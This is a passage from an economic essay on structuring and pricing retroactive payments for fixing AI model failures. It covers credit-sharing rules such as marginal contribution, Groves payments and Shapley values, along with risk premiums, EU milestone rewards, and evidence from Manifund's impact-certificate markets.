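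Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when neither firms nor workers faced competition. The effects nearly disappeared with competition, whichever side of the market it favoured. These results come from experimental labour markets, and a payer with only one capable contractor would not have this protection.

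The payer could also promise to keep the same baseline for several years, but automated research or a new model may make it obsolete, as government policy did in the Amazon. A better option is to promise to keep the same rule for setting the baseline. If the rule ties the baseline to untreated models or a public repair tool, the baseline can change every year without being affected by the contractor's own results. The contractor can then fix an eighth failure this year without making next year's target harder, provided that its methods don't spread to the comparison models.

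## Dividing credit among several contributors

Once the payer has estimated what would have happened without the contract, it knows how large a gain to pay for. If several teams produced that gain together, or raced each other to the same result, the payer must also decide how to divide the money among them.

### Paying each team for what it adds

A team's marginal contribution is the total gain with the team minus the total gain without it. If V is the value of what a group of teams achieves, a payer who uses this rule pays team i

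**V(all teams) − V(all teams except i)**

Team i cannot change the second term, so it receives every extra dollar of value it creates. Taking the other teams' decisions as given, it will do any work that is worth more than it costs, and no other work.

However, the payments may not add up to the gain. Suppose two teams produce a fix worth $1 million. If either could have done it alone, removing one team changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero and the payer owes nothing. If the fix has two essential parts and each team makes one, removing either team loses the whole fix, so each has a marginal contribution of $1 million and the payer owes $2 million.

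The zero discourages wasteful duplication, though it looks unfair. An attempt at one of the hard failures costs $300,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. If a fix is worth $1.3 million, one team produces an expected $390,000 of value, a net gain of $90,000. Adding a second team raises the chance of a fix from 30% to 51%. That increase is worth $273,000, but the second attempt costs $300,000.

Under the marginal rule, a team collects $1.3 million only if it succeeds and its rival fails. If both teams enter, each expects to collect $273,000, which is not enough to cover its costs, so one stays out. If a $1.3 million prize instead goes to whichever team succeeds, with a coin toss if both do, each expects $331,500. Both teams then enter, and the net gain falls to $63,000.

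### Groves payments

Marginal-contribution payments belong to a family of rules named after Theodore Groves. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves considers a large organisation whose head makes decisions using reports from its division managers. A manager who cares only about their own division's profit may gain by sending a false report. Under Groves's rule, each manager receives their own division's profit, plus the profit the head expects from the other divisions, minus a fixed charge. The manager's expected pay then rises and falls with the expected profit of the whole organisation, so lying no longer helps.

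*Incentive-based Decentralization* states the principle more simply: each person should pay for the cost their choice imposes on everyone else, or be paid for the benefit. Suppose a payer can lend a block of computing time to one of two teams. Team A would use it to produce $300,000 of value and team B $200,000, and each team keeps the value it produces. If the loan is free, both teams will exaggerate how much they would produce. If the winner has to pay the value that the other team loses, A takes the block and pays $200,000. B could win by claiming $400,000, but it would then pay $300,000 for something worth $200,000.

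Groves compares the fixed charge to the price of a franchise. The charge lets the payer recover money without changing what a team gains from doing better work. In the two-part fix, the payer could credit each team with the full $1 million and charge each $600,000, leaving each with $400,000. But if the fix failed, each team would owe $600,000, which few research teams could pay.

### Why sharing a fixed pot weakens effort

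The payer could avoid owing $2 million by splitting $1 million between the two teams, but each team would then receive only part of the value it adds. With an equal split, a team that could spend $60,000 to raise the gain by $100,000 would receive only $50,000 more, so it would not spend the money.

Changing the shares does not solve this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) presents a proof of Holmstrom's result that, if the payer sees only the joint outcome, no rule that always pays out exactly the value of that outcome can make every team work as hard as it should. The payer can't tell who slacked, so a poor outcome has to reduce every team's pay by enough to deter it from slacking. With two teams, total pay must fall by about twice the lost value, but under such a rule it falls only by the lost value.

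The payer therefore has to keep some of the money when the result is poor. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, sees this as a reason to put an outside party in charge of pay. In Border's version, each team earns a bonus larger than its costs if the joint result reaches a target, and nothing otherwise. If each half of the fix costs $300,000, the payer could promise each team $400,000 for a complete fix. A team that slacks then saves at most $300,000 and loses $400,000. But a team that expects its partner to slack will also do nothing.

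In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found that such contracts do not generally produce the best level of effort when team members dislike risk. This is a serious limitation for small research groups, which could lose their whole bonus because of somebody else's mistake.

*Joint Production in Teams* finds that if the payer can measure enough separate outputs, rather than only the joint result, a rule can almost always pay out the exact gain and still give the right incentives. For two teams that each make one hidden choice, the payer needs at least three outputs. If the payer can test each half of the fix on its own, writing two contracts is simpler.

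### The Shapley value

A team's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over every order in which the teams could have arrived. With two teams, each arrives first in one of the two possible orders. If either team alone would have been enough, the first to arrive adds $1 million and the second adds nothing. If both are necessary, the first adds nothing and the second adds $1 million. Each team therefore averages $500,000 in both cases.

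| Rule | Either team is enough | Both teams are necessary | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | $0 each | $1M each | Value that nobody else would have supplied |
| Groves payment with a $600,000 charge | $400,000 each | $400,000 each | Anything that raises the total |
| Shapley value | $500,000 each | $500,000 each | Average importance to the result |
| Winner takes all | $1M to the first to finish | $1M to whoever finishes the fix | Speed and the final step |
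| Share agreed in advance, 60:40 | $600,000 and $400,000 | $600,000 and $400,000 | Joining, and part of any extra value |

The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties: the payments add up to the total, teams that contribute equally receive equal amounts, a team that never adds anything receives nothing, and each team's credit for two separate projects combined is the sum of its credit for each.

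### The argument among philanthropists

Charitable funders face the same problem when they estimate how much good their money did. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, measure this by a donor's counterfactual value, another name for the marginal contribution. Sempere argued in *Shapley values* (2019) that they should use the Shapley value instead.

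In one of his examples, two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If they choose the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, since the project needed both donations. That looks better than 10, but the separate projects would have done 20 units in total. Under the Shapley value, each donor gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, which is less than the 10 from a separate one.

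Two donors who each maximize counterfactual value may not fund a joint project, even when it would be better than two separate ones. Each donor takes the other's choice as given, and one who expects the other to fund a separate project does best to do the same, because neither can complete the joint project alone.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied with the case where the other donor has already paid. The remaining donor can now do 15 units of good or 10, and a simple use of the Shapley value would lead them to choose 10. Ord suggested treating settled decisions as part of the background and dividing credit only among people whose decisions are still "live". Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, objected that this would encourage people to commit early to a favourite charity to attract other people's money. Another participant argued that large funders rarely face settled decisions, because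 other funders respond to them year after year.

Both Shapley value and counterfactual value can mislead a safety funder. Suppose a foundation has $300,000 and can pay for one of two repairs. The first is worth $3 million, but a government will almost certainly pay for it anyway. The second is worth $1 million, and nobody else will fund it. A naive Shapley calculation credits the foundation with half of the first repair, or $1.5 million, so the foundation chooses that repair even though its money adds almost nothing there. Counterfactual value correctly favors the second repair. But if two foundations each wrongly assume that the other will pay for a repair, both calculate a counterfactual value of zero and nobody pays.

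Sempere's first post also gave an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. The two teams working on the $1.3 million fix are a counterexample if they decide separately. Each team's Shapley value is half of 51% of $1.3 million, or $331,500, which is the same as its expected prize. Both teams enter, although the second team costs more than it adds.

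In the second post, Sempere was less enthusiastic and listed several problems. If two organisations are both essential to a $1 million result, each receives $500,000. If one of them splits into two essential parts, those parts together receive about $667,000. Someone who tells a researcher about a problem can earn as much credit as someone who does half the work. Sempere also warned against using the same measure to divide credit for past work and to encourage future work.

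Counterfactual value has its own loophole, which Ozzie Gooen pointed out in a comment that Sempere quotes. In an AI version, a developer might introduce a fault that does $1 million of damage unless a contractor repairs it. After the repair, the developer's counterfactual harm is zero and the contractor's contribution is $1 million. The two could repeat this and share the money. Under the Shapley value, the developer owes $500,000 and the contractor receives $500,000, so together they gain nothing.

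A Shapley calculation also takes much more guesswork. With ten contributors, the payer has to estimate the value that each of 1,022 smaller groups would have produced without the rest, and even a single baseline is hard to estimate.

### Two payers for one result

Counterfactual contributions can also add up to more than the total when the contributors are funders. In another of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets and so attracts $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have done half as much good with the money. Their counterfactual contributions are $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to $1.6 million, but together they bought only $1.4 million worth of nets. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to the correct total.

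If two foundations each promise $400,000 for the same easy fix, the contractor collects $800,000 for $50,000 of work, and both foundations report a fix. The second promise added nothing, because the first was more than enough. If a hard failure requires a price of $1 million, two promises of $500,000 are both necessary. Each foundation can truthfully say that the contractor would not have tried without its money, but anyone who adds up their reports will count the same fix twice.

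Payers can avoid paying twice for the same fix by keeping a shared register of what they have promised and agreeing on one price per fix. Contracts can also require contractors to disclose other payments. But if two payers each deduct what the other pays, the contractor may receive nothing, so the contracts must say who pays first or how the payers will divide the bill.

Payers may hide their plans if others respond by giving less. In 2014, a donor told the charity evaluator GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive a total of $6 million. If GiveWell counted the donor's money towards that total, SCI would receive about $6 million, but if the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have received about $7 million. Sempere proposed sharing the benefit of cooperation equally. Under his simplest assumptions,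 half of the donor's $1 million adds to SCI's budget and the other half frees money for GiveWell's preferred alternative. Safety funders could agree on a similar split before they announce their prizes.

### Earlier results and partial progress

Prizes encourage secrecy, which can delay a winning fix because such fixes often depend on tools or methods that somebody else published. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes the choice facing a researcher who has solved one stage of a problem. Publishing secures the credit for that stage but lets competitors catch up, while staying quiet risks that credit but improves the chance of winning the next stage.

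The size of the first prize can determine whether a team publishes its first-stage result. Suppose two equally fast teams race through two equally hard stages, and the chance of a breakthrough in any week does not depend on how long a team has been trying. The first stage pays $200,000 and the second pays $800,000. A team that solves the first stage can publish and collect $200,000, plus an even chance of winning $800,000, for an expected total of $600,000.

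Suppose two equally matched teams compete for $1 million, with $200,000 for solving the first stage of a problem and $800,000 for solving the second. One team solves the first stage and must decide whether to publish. If it publishes, it takes the first prize and has an even chance of winning the second, which is worth an average of $600,000. If it stays quiet, it has an even chance of solving the second stage before its rival solves the first, in which case it wins the whole $1 million. Otherwise the rival publishes and takes the first prize, and each team has an even chance of winning the second. Staying quiet is worth an average of $700,000, so the team does that while its rival repeats the first stage. With prizes of $400,000 and $600,000, publishing is worth $700,000 and secrecy $650,000. In this race, publishing pays better only if the first prize is more than a third of the total.

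Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2014), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, looked for ways to speed up longer projects made up of many linked subtasks. In earlier work, summarised in *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016), Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren found that uneven credit can be best for society when researchers pursue their own rewards, and suggested giving extra credit to those who already have the most. In AI safety, this could discourage the newcomers that many prizes are meant to attract.

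Delaney would also pay for promising failures if the team shares what it learned. A report that an approach doesn't work can save the next team from spending $300,000 on it. The payer has to check that the attempt was serious, or contractors will charge for failures that took little effort.

A payment for a tool published before the contract existed cannot have caused the tool, so under Ord's approach the tool belongs to the background. But if the payer plans further contracts, a publicly known rule that earlier open work will be rewarded may persuade researchers to publish the next tool. The payer should fund these rewards separately, because taking them out of the winner's prize would give the winner a reason to hide whose work it used.

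### Parallel attempts and chains of work

When teams attempt the same fix in parallel, winner takes all is usually the most practical rule. The payer owes one price per fix and doesn't have to estimate anyone's contribution. If too many teams would enter, the payer can limit their number. If it doesn't know how many attempts are worthwhile, it can pay for a fix only if no rival also achieved it. This leaves the decision to the teams, who know their own chances better.

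That rule can discourage teams from helping each other. If team A's published tool helped team B succeed, the total without A should also exclude what the tool added to B's result. A payer who instead subtracts B's actual result from the total would penalise A for helping.

When each stage of the work depends on the one before it, it is better to agree on shares in advance and pay each team when it finishes its stage and publishes the result. Winner-takes-all would reward only the last stage, and paying each team its marginal contribution would mean paying the full value of the result for every essential stage. The Shapley value can be a starting point for the shares, but it ignores costs. If the first of two essential stages costs $100,000 and the second costs $600,000, the Shapley value splits a $1 million payment equally, which leaves the second team with a loss. A split of $300,000 and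 $700,000 would cover both teams' costs.

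## Setting the price and the premium for risk

A split that covers each team's costs when a project succeeds can still leave the teams with a loss on average, because they also pay for the projects that fail. The lowest price a contractor can accept for a result is

**break-even price = cost × (1 + required return) ÷ probability of success**

The required return is the average profit that the contractor or its investors need on the money they stake. For a hard failure, the price is $1.0 million with no required return, as before, and $1.2 million with a required return of 20%. At the higher price, the contractor expects to receive 0.3 × $1.2 million, or $360,000, for an attempt that costs $300,000, so its average profit is $60,000.

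Some of that $60,000 may compensate the contractor for waiting, and the rest is the risk premium. A contractor that borrows at 10% a year and waits two years for its money needs a return of 21% even if success is certain. The payer can reduce the compensation for waiting by testing and paying quickly.

An error in the probability matters more than an error in the required return. A payer who thinks hard attempts succeed 40% of the time would set a price of $900,000 to give a 20% return. Contractors who know the chance is 30% would expect $270,000 for $300,000 of work, so nobody would try. If the payer instead guessed 20%, it would offer $1.8 million, and contractors would expect $180,000 in rent per attempt on top of the premium.

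The premium also depends on who bears the risk. If the attempts are independent, a contractor that attempts all four hard failures has a 24% chance of earning nothing, compared with 70% for one that makes a single attempt. A foundation that pays for hundreds of projects is barely affected if one fails, so it can usually bear the risk more cheaply than a small team can.

### Paying part of the money in advance

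The payer can take on some of the risk by paying $200,000 before the work starts. The contractor then stakes only $100,000, and the prize it needs falls to $100,000 × 1.2 ÷ 0.3, or $400,000.

| | Everything on success | $200,000 in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's own stake | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Prize | $1.2M | $400,000 |
| Payer's expected cost per attempt | $360,000 | $320,000 |
| Expected premium per attempt | $60,000 | $20,000 |
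| Contractor's gain from one more percentage point of success | $12,000 | $4,000 |

The payer saves $40,000 per attempt, but the contractor has less reason to work hard. Suppose an extra training run costs $6,000 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 31%. A contractor working for the $1.2 million prize would pay for the run, but one working for $400,000 would not.

A contractor might also take the advance and do nothing. An honest attempt earns an average of $20,000 after costs, while keeping the advance earns $200,000. The payer therefore needs evidence that the contractor is spending the money on the work.

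Even teams that spend the money may have little chance of success. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of success with an attempt that costs $210,000. It would not compete for the $1.2 million prize alone, because its expected winnings would be only $60,000. With the advance, it risks only $10,000 of its own money for an expected $20,000, so it enters. In Sayed and Snyder's terms, the advance has brought back a low-cost firm that the reward would have kept out.

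Reimbursing two thirds of documented costs avoids most of these problems. The unpromising team would have to stake $70,000 for the same expected $20,000, so it would stay out. The extra $6,000 run would cost a capable contractor $2,000 and earn it $4,000, so the contractor would pay for it. In effect, the payer bears two thirds of the cost and keeps two thirds of the prize, so no decision about recorded spending changes. The arrangement still weakens the incentive for anything that does not appear on an invoice, such as careful thought, and gives contractors a reason to pad their bills.

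### How strongly to tie pay to the outcome

The linear contract model shows how a payer should balance effort against risk when the outcome can take many values. Let one unit of effort produce one unit of value, and let e units of effort cost the contractor c × e²/2, so that each further unit is harder than the last. The payer measures the outcome with noise of standard deviation σ and pays a rate β for each unit. Let r measure how much the contractor dislikes risk. The contractor values the contract at

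**fixed sum + β × e − c × e²/2 − ½ × r × β² × σ²**

The last term is the risk premium. The contractor can't change it by working harder, so it chooses the effort at which the cost of a little more work equals the rate, which is e = β/c. Together, the payer and the contractor gain the value of that effort, minus its cost and the risk premium. The rate that makes this gain largest is

**best rate = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)**

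Suppose r is 2, c is 1 and σ is 0.5, with money measured in millions of dollars. Somebody with an r of 2 would pay about $10,000 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $100,000. The best rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 1 × 0.25), or 0.67, and the risk premium is ½ × 2 × 0.67² × 0.25, or 0.11, which is about $110,000.

| Rate | Effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
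| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rate of 1 gives the contractor the full value of its work and produces the most effort, but the extra effort is worth less than the extra risk premium. At the best rate, the contractor earns an average of $444,000 from the outcome, while its effort and the risk together cost it $333,000. The payer can recover the $111,000 difference by setting a lower fixed sum or a higher baseline.

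A more accurate test justifies a higher rate. If the payer halves the noise to 0.25, the best rate rises to 0.89 and the net gain to $444,000. The payer could therefore spend up to about $110,000 on this improvement and still be better off.

The best rate is lower for contractors who can't afford a loss. A large company with an r close to zero should bear nearly all the risk. For a researcher with an r of 10, the best rate in this example is 0.29, so most of the pay should be fixed.

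The premium rises with the square of the rate, so a flat required return of 20% may understate how much the payer saves by paying in advance. The model applies only roughly, because a hard fix either succeeds or fails. If $60,000 is the right premium for the full $1.2 million prize, the formula gives an r of about 0.4. After a $200,000 advance, the same contractor would need a premium of only about $5,000, and the prize could fall to about $350,000.

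### Room for early failure

In exploratory research, a contractor chooses how hard to work and whether to try a method that may not work at all. Gustavo Manso modelled the choice of method in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, an agent can use a familiar method with known odds or try a new one with worse odds at first. If the new method succeeds, it is worth using again. If it fails, the agent loses one period and returns to the familiar method.

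Suppose a team will work on five failures in turn. Its usual method has a 50% chance of fixing each one, for an average of 2.5 fixes. A new method has a 25% chance of fixing all five and otherwise fixes none. If the team tries the new method on the first failure and returns to the usual one when that doesn't work, it averages 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2, or 2.75 fixes, so the new method is worth trying.

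If the payer cancels the contract after a failed first attempt, the new method averages only 1.25 fixes and the old one 1.5, so a team paid per fix will stay with the old method. The team will also stay with the old method if most of the money depends on the first fix, because that method is twice as likely to deliver it.

Manso found that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure and rewards success later. It may even reward early failure, since early success can suggest that the agent used the familiar method. The agent also needs a long-term commitment from the payer and quick feedback on whether the new method is working.

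Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso tested these ideas on biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), which compared two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than projects. It appoints them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time and gradually withdraws money from anyone it drops. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects, with shorter review cycles and little tolerance for failure.

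The study compared how output changed over time for 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 other scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. The researchers gave more weight to award winners who resembled the HHMI appointees. They estimated that the HHMI programme increased a scientist's publications by 39% and publications among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjustment for the papers' age. This suggests they took more risks, since scientists who were simply improving should have had fewer flops.

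HHMI differed from NIH in several ways, including the freedom it gave scientists, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. HHMI may also have picked scientists who were about to do well anyway. Both programmes gave grants, so the study compares the terms of grants and doesn't compare grants with prizes. The study still gives a payer reason to avoid frequent pass-or-fail milestones when it wants a new approach to alignment. That reason doesn't apply to the six easy failures, because a familiar method works every time and researchers don't need to explore.

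### Asking contractors what they need

A payer needs to know the cost and the chance of success to calculate the break-even price, but contractors have an incentive to exaggerate the difficulty. Auctions and menus of contracts can reveal some of this information. Rehse, Valet and Walter propose a survey that penalizes exaggeration.

The survey is part of the Safe Generative AI Innovation Program, a December 2024 proposal for EU milestone payments. The first developer to reach each milestone would collect a fixed reward and give the EU access to its model. The others could still compete for the next milestone, which would be harder and pay more. A board of experts would advise on the milestones, measures and rewards.

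Any company, university or other institution could enter, using any technical approach. The EU might require entrants to have a base in Europe or to release their models openly, but Rehse, Valet and Walter would add such conditions only if the incentives stayed the same. They hope the milestones will lead developers to something like scaling laws for safety, so that more spending predictably brings more safety. Investors have put billions of dollars into capability partly because spending on it brings predictable gains.

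To set each reward, the EU would first announce that it intended to commit significant funding. Developers would then have to register to compete for the next milestone's reward. The EU would ask a random sample of them two questions: the smallest reward for which they would try to reach the milestone first, and the most they would pay for a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models. It would use the range of answers to choose a reward large enough to attract serious competition, and could repeat the survey for each later milestone.

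The second question is meant to encourage honest answers to the first, through a method called choice-matching. The method relies on developers with expensive plans also valuing GPUs more. The EU would match each respondent with another who named a similar minimum reward, and would sell the respondent a GPU at the price the other had offered to pay. Ideally, the respondent would have to buy it.

Suppose developers that need $10 million value a GPU at $20,000, and those that need $20 million value one at $30,000. A developer that needs $10 million but claims to need $20 million would have to pay $30,000 for a GPU and would lose $10,000. That is a small penalty if the false answer raises the reward. With a 10% chance of winning, an extra $1 million in the reward is worth $100,000 on average, so the developer would have to buy more than ten GPUs at $30,000 each for the lie to lose money. This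 is a serious problem in a field with few leading developers, because one answer could noticeably change the reward.

The sale also rewards a developer for understating its needs. A developer that needs $20 million but claims to need $10 million would get a GPU worth $30,000 to it for $20,000. The payer could correct this by drawing a price at random and selling the GPU at that price only if the matched respondent would have paid it. A developer matched with a respondent who values the GPU less than it does would then sometimes miss a GPU it wanted, and one matched with a respondent who values the GPU more would sometimes have to pay more than the GPU is worth to it.

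Rehse, Valet and Walter acknowledge that respondents might not understand the survey or might collude to inflate their answers. They think careful design could limit both problems, and that imprecise information about the necessary reward is better than none.

The first question is also hard to answer honestly, because a developer's minimum reward depends on how many rivals it expects. On a hard failure, one rival raises the break-even price from $1.0 million to about $1.18 million. A larger reward attracts more rivals, which raises the reward each one needs.

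Even with perfect answers, the payer faces a trade-off, because a higher reward attracts more developers but also increases the rent, which is the amount paid beyond what the winner needed. Suppose five developers need rewards of at least $4 million, $6 million, $9 million, $12 million and $20 million. A reward of $12 million attracts four of them, but if the developer that needed only $4 million wins, $8 million of the payment is rent. Rehse, Valet and Walter would set the reward on the high side when in doubt, because safe AI would be very valuable. That is reasonable for a breakthrough nobody is close to, but expensive for a milestone that one company is about to reach.

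### Who keeps the gain in an impact market

If a contractor can't wait for a retroactive payment, an investor can pay the costs and collect the reward. Manifund, a non-profit that runs a funding website, has tried this with impact certificates, which are shares in whatever a payer later gives for a project's success. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered the arrangement in *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* to applicants whose projects he did not fund. Five grant programmes, including his own next round and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying certificates from successful projects a year later.

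A critic objected that the payers could lose all the benefit of finding a bargain. Suppose a project costs $1 and would be worth $10 to a payer. With an ordinary grant, the payer spends $1 and has $9 left for other work. If it instead pays what the finished project is worth, the $10 goes to whoever put up the $1. That could be an investor, or founders who could afford it and kept all their shares, and either would receive $9 in rent, the amount above the project's cost.

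The organisers had a different rule in mind, in which a payer would divide the grant it would have made in advance by the probability of success. For example, a fund that would have given $20,000 for a conference with a 50% chance of going well would pay $40,000 afterwards if it succeeded. Under this rule, the payer gives $1 for the $1 project if success was certain, and keeps the $9. For a hard failure, a $300,000 grant divided by 30% gives $1.0 million, the break-even price with no required return.

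The rule therefore includes no premium for risk. An investor who pays for the conference has an even chance of receiving $40,000 or nothing, and makes no profit on average. If the investor required an average return of 20%, the payment would have to be $48,000. Someone who had discussed the design with Alexander worried less about the payers than about the investors, who seemed to be taking on extra risk without a premium.

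Investors can profit under this rule only if they judge projects better than the payer does. If an investor correctly sees that the conference has an 80% chance of success, the $20,000 investment returns $32,000 on average. A payer may want to reward that skill, but an investor who agrees with the payer would do better to keep the money.

The rule also fails for projects that the payer would have rejected. Suppose a project costs $10, and the payer sees only a 1% chance that it will produce $100 of value. The payer would give no grant, and zero divided by any probability is zero, so the payment would be zero even if an investor who sees a better chance funds the project and it succeeds. One of the organisers argued that the payer should then give the full $100. By the payer's own estimate, 99 of every 100 such projects would fail and cost it nothing, so it would spend only $1 per project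 on average. The critic replied that a payer who always gives the full value never gains from the exchange.

Another participant pointed out that Alexander had already had a chance to fund these projects cheaply, so he could not have expected to lose many bargains. But a founder could deliberately write a weak application, fund the project privately and sell the success at full value. The same participant suggested repaying investors in full and giving them only part of any value above that. The critic thought founders could exploit this too, by buying their own certificates at an inflated price. A payer could prevent this by reimbursing documented costs instead of the certificate's price.

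### What the markets paid

Manifund had already tested certificates in 2023 on forecasting projects. According to *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, and five judges later estimated what each project was worth. The payers planned to base their offers on the median estimates, but raised them for two projects they especially liked and spent about $31,000 in total. Some of this went to founders who had kept shares, so investors as a group lost money. Only three projects made a profit for their investors, two of them because of the raised offers.

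The third profitable project resembled the critic's example. An investor bought every share in a university course on reasoning from its teacher for $300, and the judges valued the course at $7,500. The investor received 25 times the stake, and the teacher was due nothing. Alexander regretted this and invited the teacher to ask him to cover some expenses. On the other 17 projects, investors recovered at most 72 cents per dollar.

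The judges' disagreements added another risk. Four of them put a low value on an unfinished project in India, while the fifth valued it at $50,000. The median was $1,000. Alexander offered the founder and main investor a choice between $1,000 now and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

The investors did not choose especially well either. They spent the most, $8,000, on subsidies for prediction markets that the judges found hard to distinguish from existing ones. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website of forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. One of the judges doubted, in Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, that investors, himself included, had been good at picking the winners.

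Manifund reported that investors in the 2024 market put about $50,000 into 12 projects with a combined valuation of about $200,000. Alexander had given $1.35 million in direct grants to 33 projects from the same round. To get more people investing, Manifund had to give volunteers budgets of $500 each, and they helped allocate about $17,000. Some found the valuations and auction too confusing. Because investors could only donate their winnings to charity, the market is also a poor test of the premium a commercial investor would require.

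Payment for that round was due in 2025. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander wrote that he had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet", without specifying the round. Manifund's later retrospective, *What happened to impact markets*, gives no payout figure for 2024. It concludes that the plan to prove the idea through small tests did not work out because the complications were not worth it for such small sums.

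In its review of 2023, Manifund said the hardest part of building the market was finding someone to pay for finished projects. In 2024, it ran a smaller market for projects that helped an online forecasting community. It paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but investors had given the best ones no money in advance, so Manifund thought a simple prize would have worked just as well.

The retrospective suggests that founders of charitable projects could set up ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares, and large funders could later pay the company a prize. Lawyers and investors already understand shares, so this would remove much of the confusion. It would not settle how large the prize should be. If a funder paid the full value of a success that cost little to produce, the windfall would go to the shareholders.

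### Paying for gambles

The most serious objection to retroactive funding is that it may encourage projects that risk doing harm. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that certificates for disastrous projects and useless ones are both worth nothing. Investors therefore care about how much good a project might do but not how much harm.

Suppose a team could spend $50,000 to publish a tool that finds ways around AI models' safeguards. There is a 20% chance that developers will use it to do $2 million of good, and an 80% chance that criminals will use it to do $1 million of harm. On average, the project does $400,000 of net harm. But if a payer later pays investors the full value of a good result, they can expect an average of $400,000 (20% of $2 million) for a $50,000 investment.

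Ordinary grants can also go to harmful projects, but a grant-maker who expects a project to do net harm will refuse to fund it. In a market, somebody may profit from funding a project even if everyone agrees it is harmful on average. The projects most likely to need such a market are also those that careful funders have already turned down. The essay highlights this problem for work on catastrophic risks, where a mistake could spread dangerous information or intensify the race between AI companies.

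Traders can't correct the price by betting against a bad project. If a certificate has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worth nothing, its average value is $100,000, however much harm the project does in the other cases. Anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

One proposed remedy is to cap the payment at the project's expected value before it started, counting possible harm. The payer would then pay nothing for the tool, even if it turned out well. Taken literally, however, this cap would also stop useful work. If a hard fix is worth $1.3 million and an attempt has a 30% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of $390,000. A contractor paid $390,000 only on success can expect $117,000 on average, far less than the $300,000 an attempt costs. The payer should instead use expected value to decide whether a project qualifies, and then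 pay the normal price.

Even then, the payer has to judge the original odds after seeing the result. A payer who knows that the tool did good may come to believe it had a 50% chance of doing so. The project would then appear to have had an expected value of $500,000. An investor who foresees this error expects 20% of that, or $100,000, which is twice the cost. One careful payer can't prevent the problem, because the price of a certificate depends on the most generous payer who might appear later.

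The Impact Markets team, which was building a marketplace for certificates, thought the risk was real but manageable. Prizes have long rewarded good outcomes without counting the risks taken to achieve them, and they don't routinely cause disasters. Anyone with money and an online following can already promise to reward dangerous work. The team also controlled its website, so it could remove certificates, limit their value or shut the market down. In return, it expected payers to save a lot of effort, because if only a tenth of projects succeed, a payer who judges only the successes has a tenth as many to assess.

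Critics replied that adding a new way to reward dangerous work isn't safe just because others already exist. The team's controls would protect only its own marketplace, and its success might encourage others to open markets without such controls. The essay also warns that people who build such a market may hope to sell certificates in their own work. They would then gain if the market did good but lose nothing if it did harm, so the essay recommends paying them only in advance.

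Other readers compared impact markets with ordinary start-ups, whose shareholders also profit from success without being liable for all the harm the company does. Countries accept this because it encourages useful investment. A defender of the essay answered that start-ups usually grow if they do good and stop if they do harm, and that people they injure can sue. Those checks work poorly when a single publication or experiment could do lasting damage.

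One reader proposed making each project deposit money that the payer could destroy if it judged the project harmful. In the example, the investor expects a profit of $350,000 and has an 80% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit would have to exceed about $440,000 to deter the investment. Few honest research teams could set aside that much. Someone would also have to estimate each project's possible harm in advance, which retroactive funding is supposed to avoid.

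A second proposal would require each project to buy insurance before it starts. A trusted board would later assess any harm and the insurer would pay for it, so the insurer would have its own reasons to estimate the risk carefully. Insurance for the safeguard tool would cost at least 80% of $1 million, or $800,000, which is twice the expected reward, so nobody would fund the project. The proposal works for harms that an insurer can afford to cover and a board can measure. No insurer could cover a global catastrophe or estimate its probability from experience.

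Contracts for a fixed list of repairs are much less exposed to this problem. The contractor can work on a private copy of the model, and the payer can check for side effects before anyone releases the repair. The danger is greatest in an open-ended prize for whatever turns out to have done the most good. The payer of such a prize could require approval before any work that might cause serious harm, and refuse to pay for good results obtained without that approval. Reviewing the plans would take some of the expert time that paying by result was meant to save, but only for the dangerous projects.

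## How easy cases distort effort and measurement

Overpaying for a success wastes money, and it does further harm if the price changes what contractors do. In the ten-failure example, contractors fix the six easy failures, ignore the four hard ones and otherwise behave honestly. In real schemes, some contractors have gone further, either by creating more of the problem they were paid to remove or by choosing when to admit that a case had failed.

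### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. Some of them made extra HFC-23 to earn carbon credits. The Clean Development Mechanism gave a factory one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. It counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

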